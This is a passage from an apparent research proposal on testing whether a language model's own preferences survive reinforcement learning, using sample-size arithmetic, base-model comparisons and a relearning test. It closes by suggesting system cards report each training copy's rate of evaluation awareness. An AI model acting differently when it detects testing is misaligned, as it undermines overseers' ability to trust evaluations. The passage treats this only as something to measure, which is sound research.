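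The number of situations matters more than the number of replies. Suppose that replies to the same situation have a correlation of 0.5. With n replies in total and m per situation, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1) × 0.5). For 2,000 replies, 200 situations with 10 replies each are equivalent to about 364 independent observations, but 20 situations with 100 replies each are equivalent to only about 40. The standard error of a 50 percent rate is 2.6 percentage points in the first case and 7.9 in the second. Only the set with 200 situations could reliably detect a ten-point change.

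For the base model, researchers would have to elicit choices with several sets of sample conversations and report how much the choices vary across sets. If that variation were as large as the later change, the comparison with the base model would be inconclusive, though comparisons among later copies could still be informative.

Finally, the researchers would retrain the copies whose choices had changed and look for savings. They would train one group on human choices in unrelated situations and another on an invented pattern of choices, equally far from the model's current behavior in KL divergence. If the first group regained human choices faster than the second learned the invented pattern, and did so in situations absent from the retraining, some trace of the old tendency probably remained in the weights.

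| Prediction of people | The model's own choices | After retraining | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Hold | Not needed | The disposition survived in the tested situations |
| Holds | Change | Human choices return quickly | A new default covers an old tendency |
| Holds | Change | No faster than the invented pattern | The model can simulate people but shows no sign of the old tendency |
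| Declines | Hold | Not needed | The disposition survived, though the model simulates others less well |
| Declines | Change | No faster than the invented pattern | Erasure is likely, though another method might still recover the tendency |

Murthy and colleagues' study, which used copies saved at even intervals during eight training runs, is the closest existing version discussed here. But they started from instruction-tuned models, gave each only one pass of preference training, and included no relearning test. Their basic question also mixes prediction with choice, because they ask the model what a named speaker would most likely say, then tell it to pick the phrase "you would say". They also ran first- and second-person versions of the question but averaged the results. Reporting those versions separately would be an easy first step.

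The full experiment is most practical with open models. Binz and colleagues describe the Olmo 3 family as fully open and reproducible, so an outside group with enough computing power could repeat the training and save whatever copies of the model it needed. Researchers have already compared Olmo models at the end of successive training stages, but these comparisons can't separate the effect of more reinforcement learning from the effect of switching methods.

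Usually, only the developer of a closed model can test its intermediate copies. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report that accompanied its release, lists the tasks the model most and least prefers. Marks and colleagues used that list for the coin-flip test, which therefore provides measurements at two points, the base model and the finished one. A system card would support the full comparison if it included results for several copies from a single reinforcement learning run, all tested with the same prompts, and each copy's rate of evaluation awareness.
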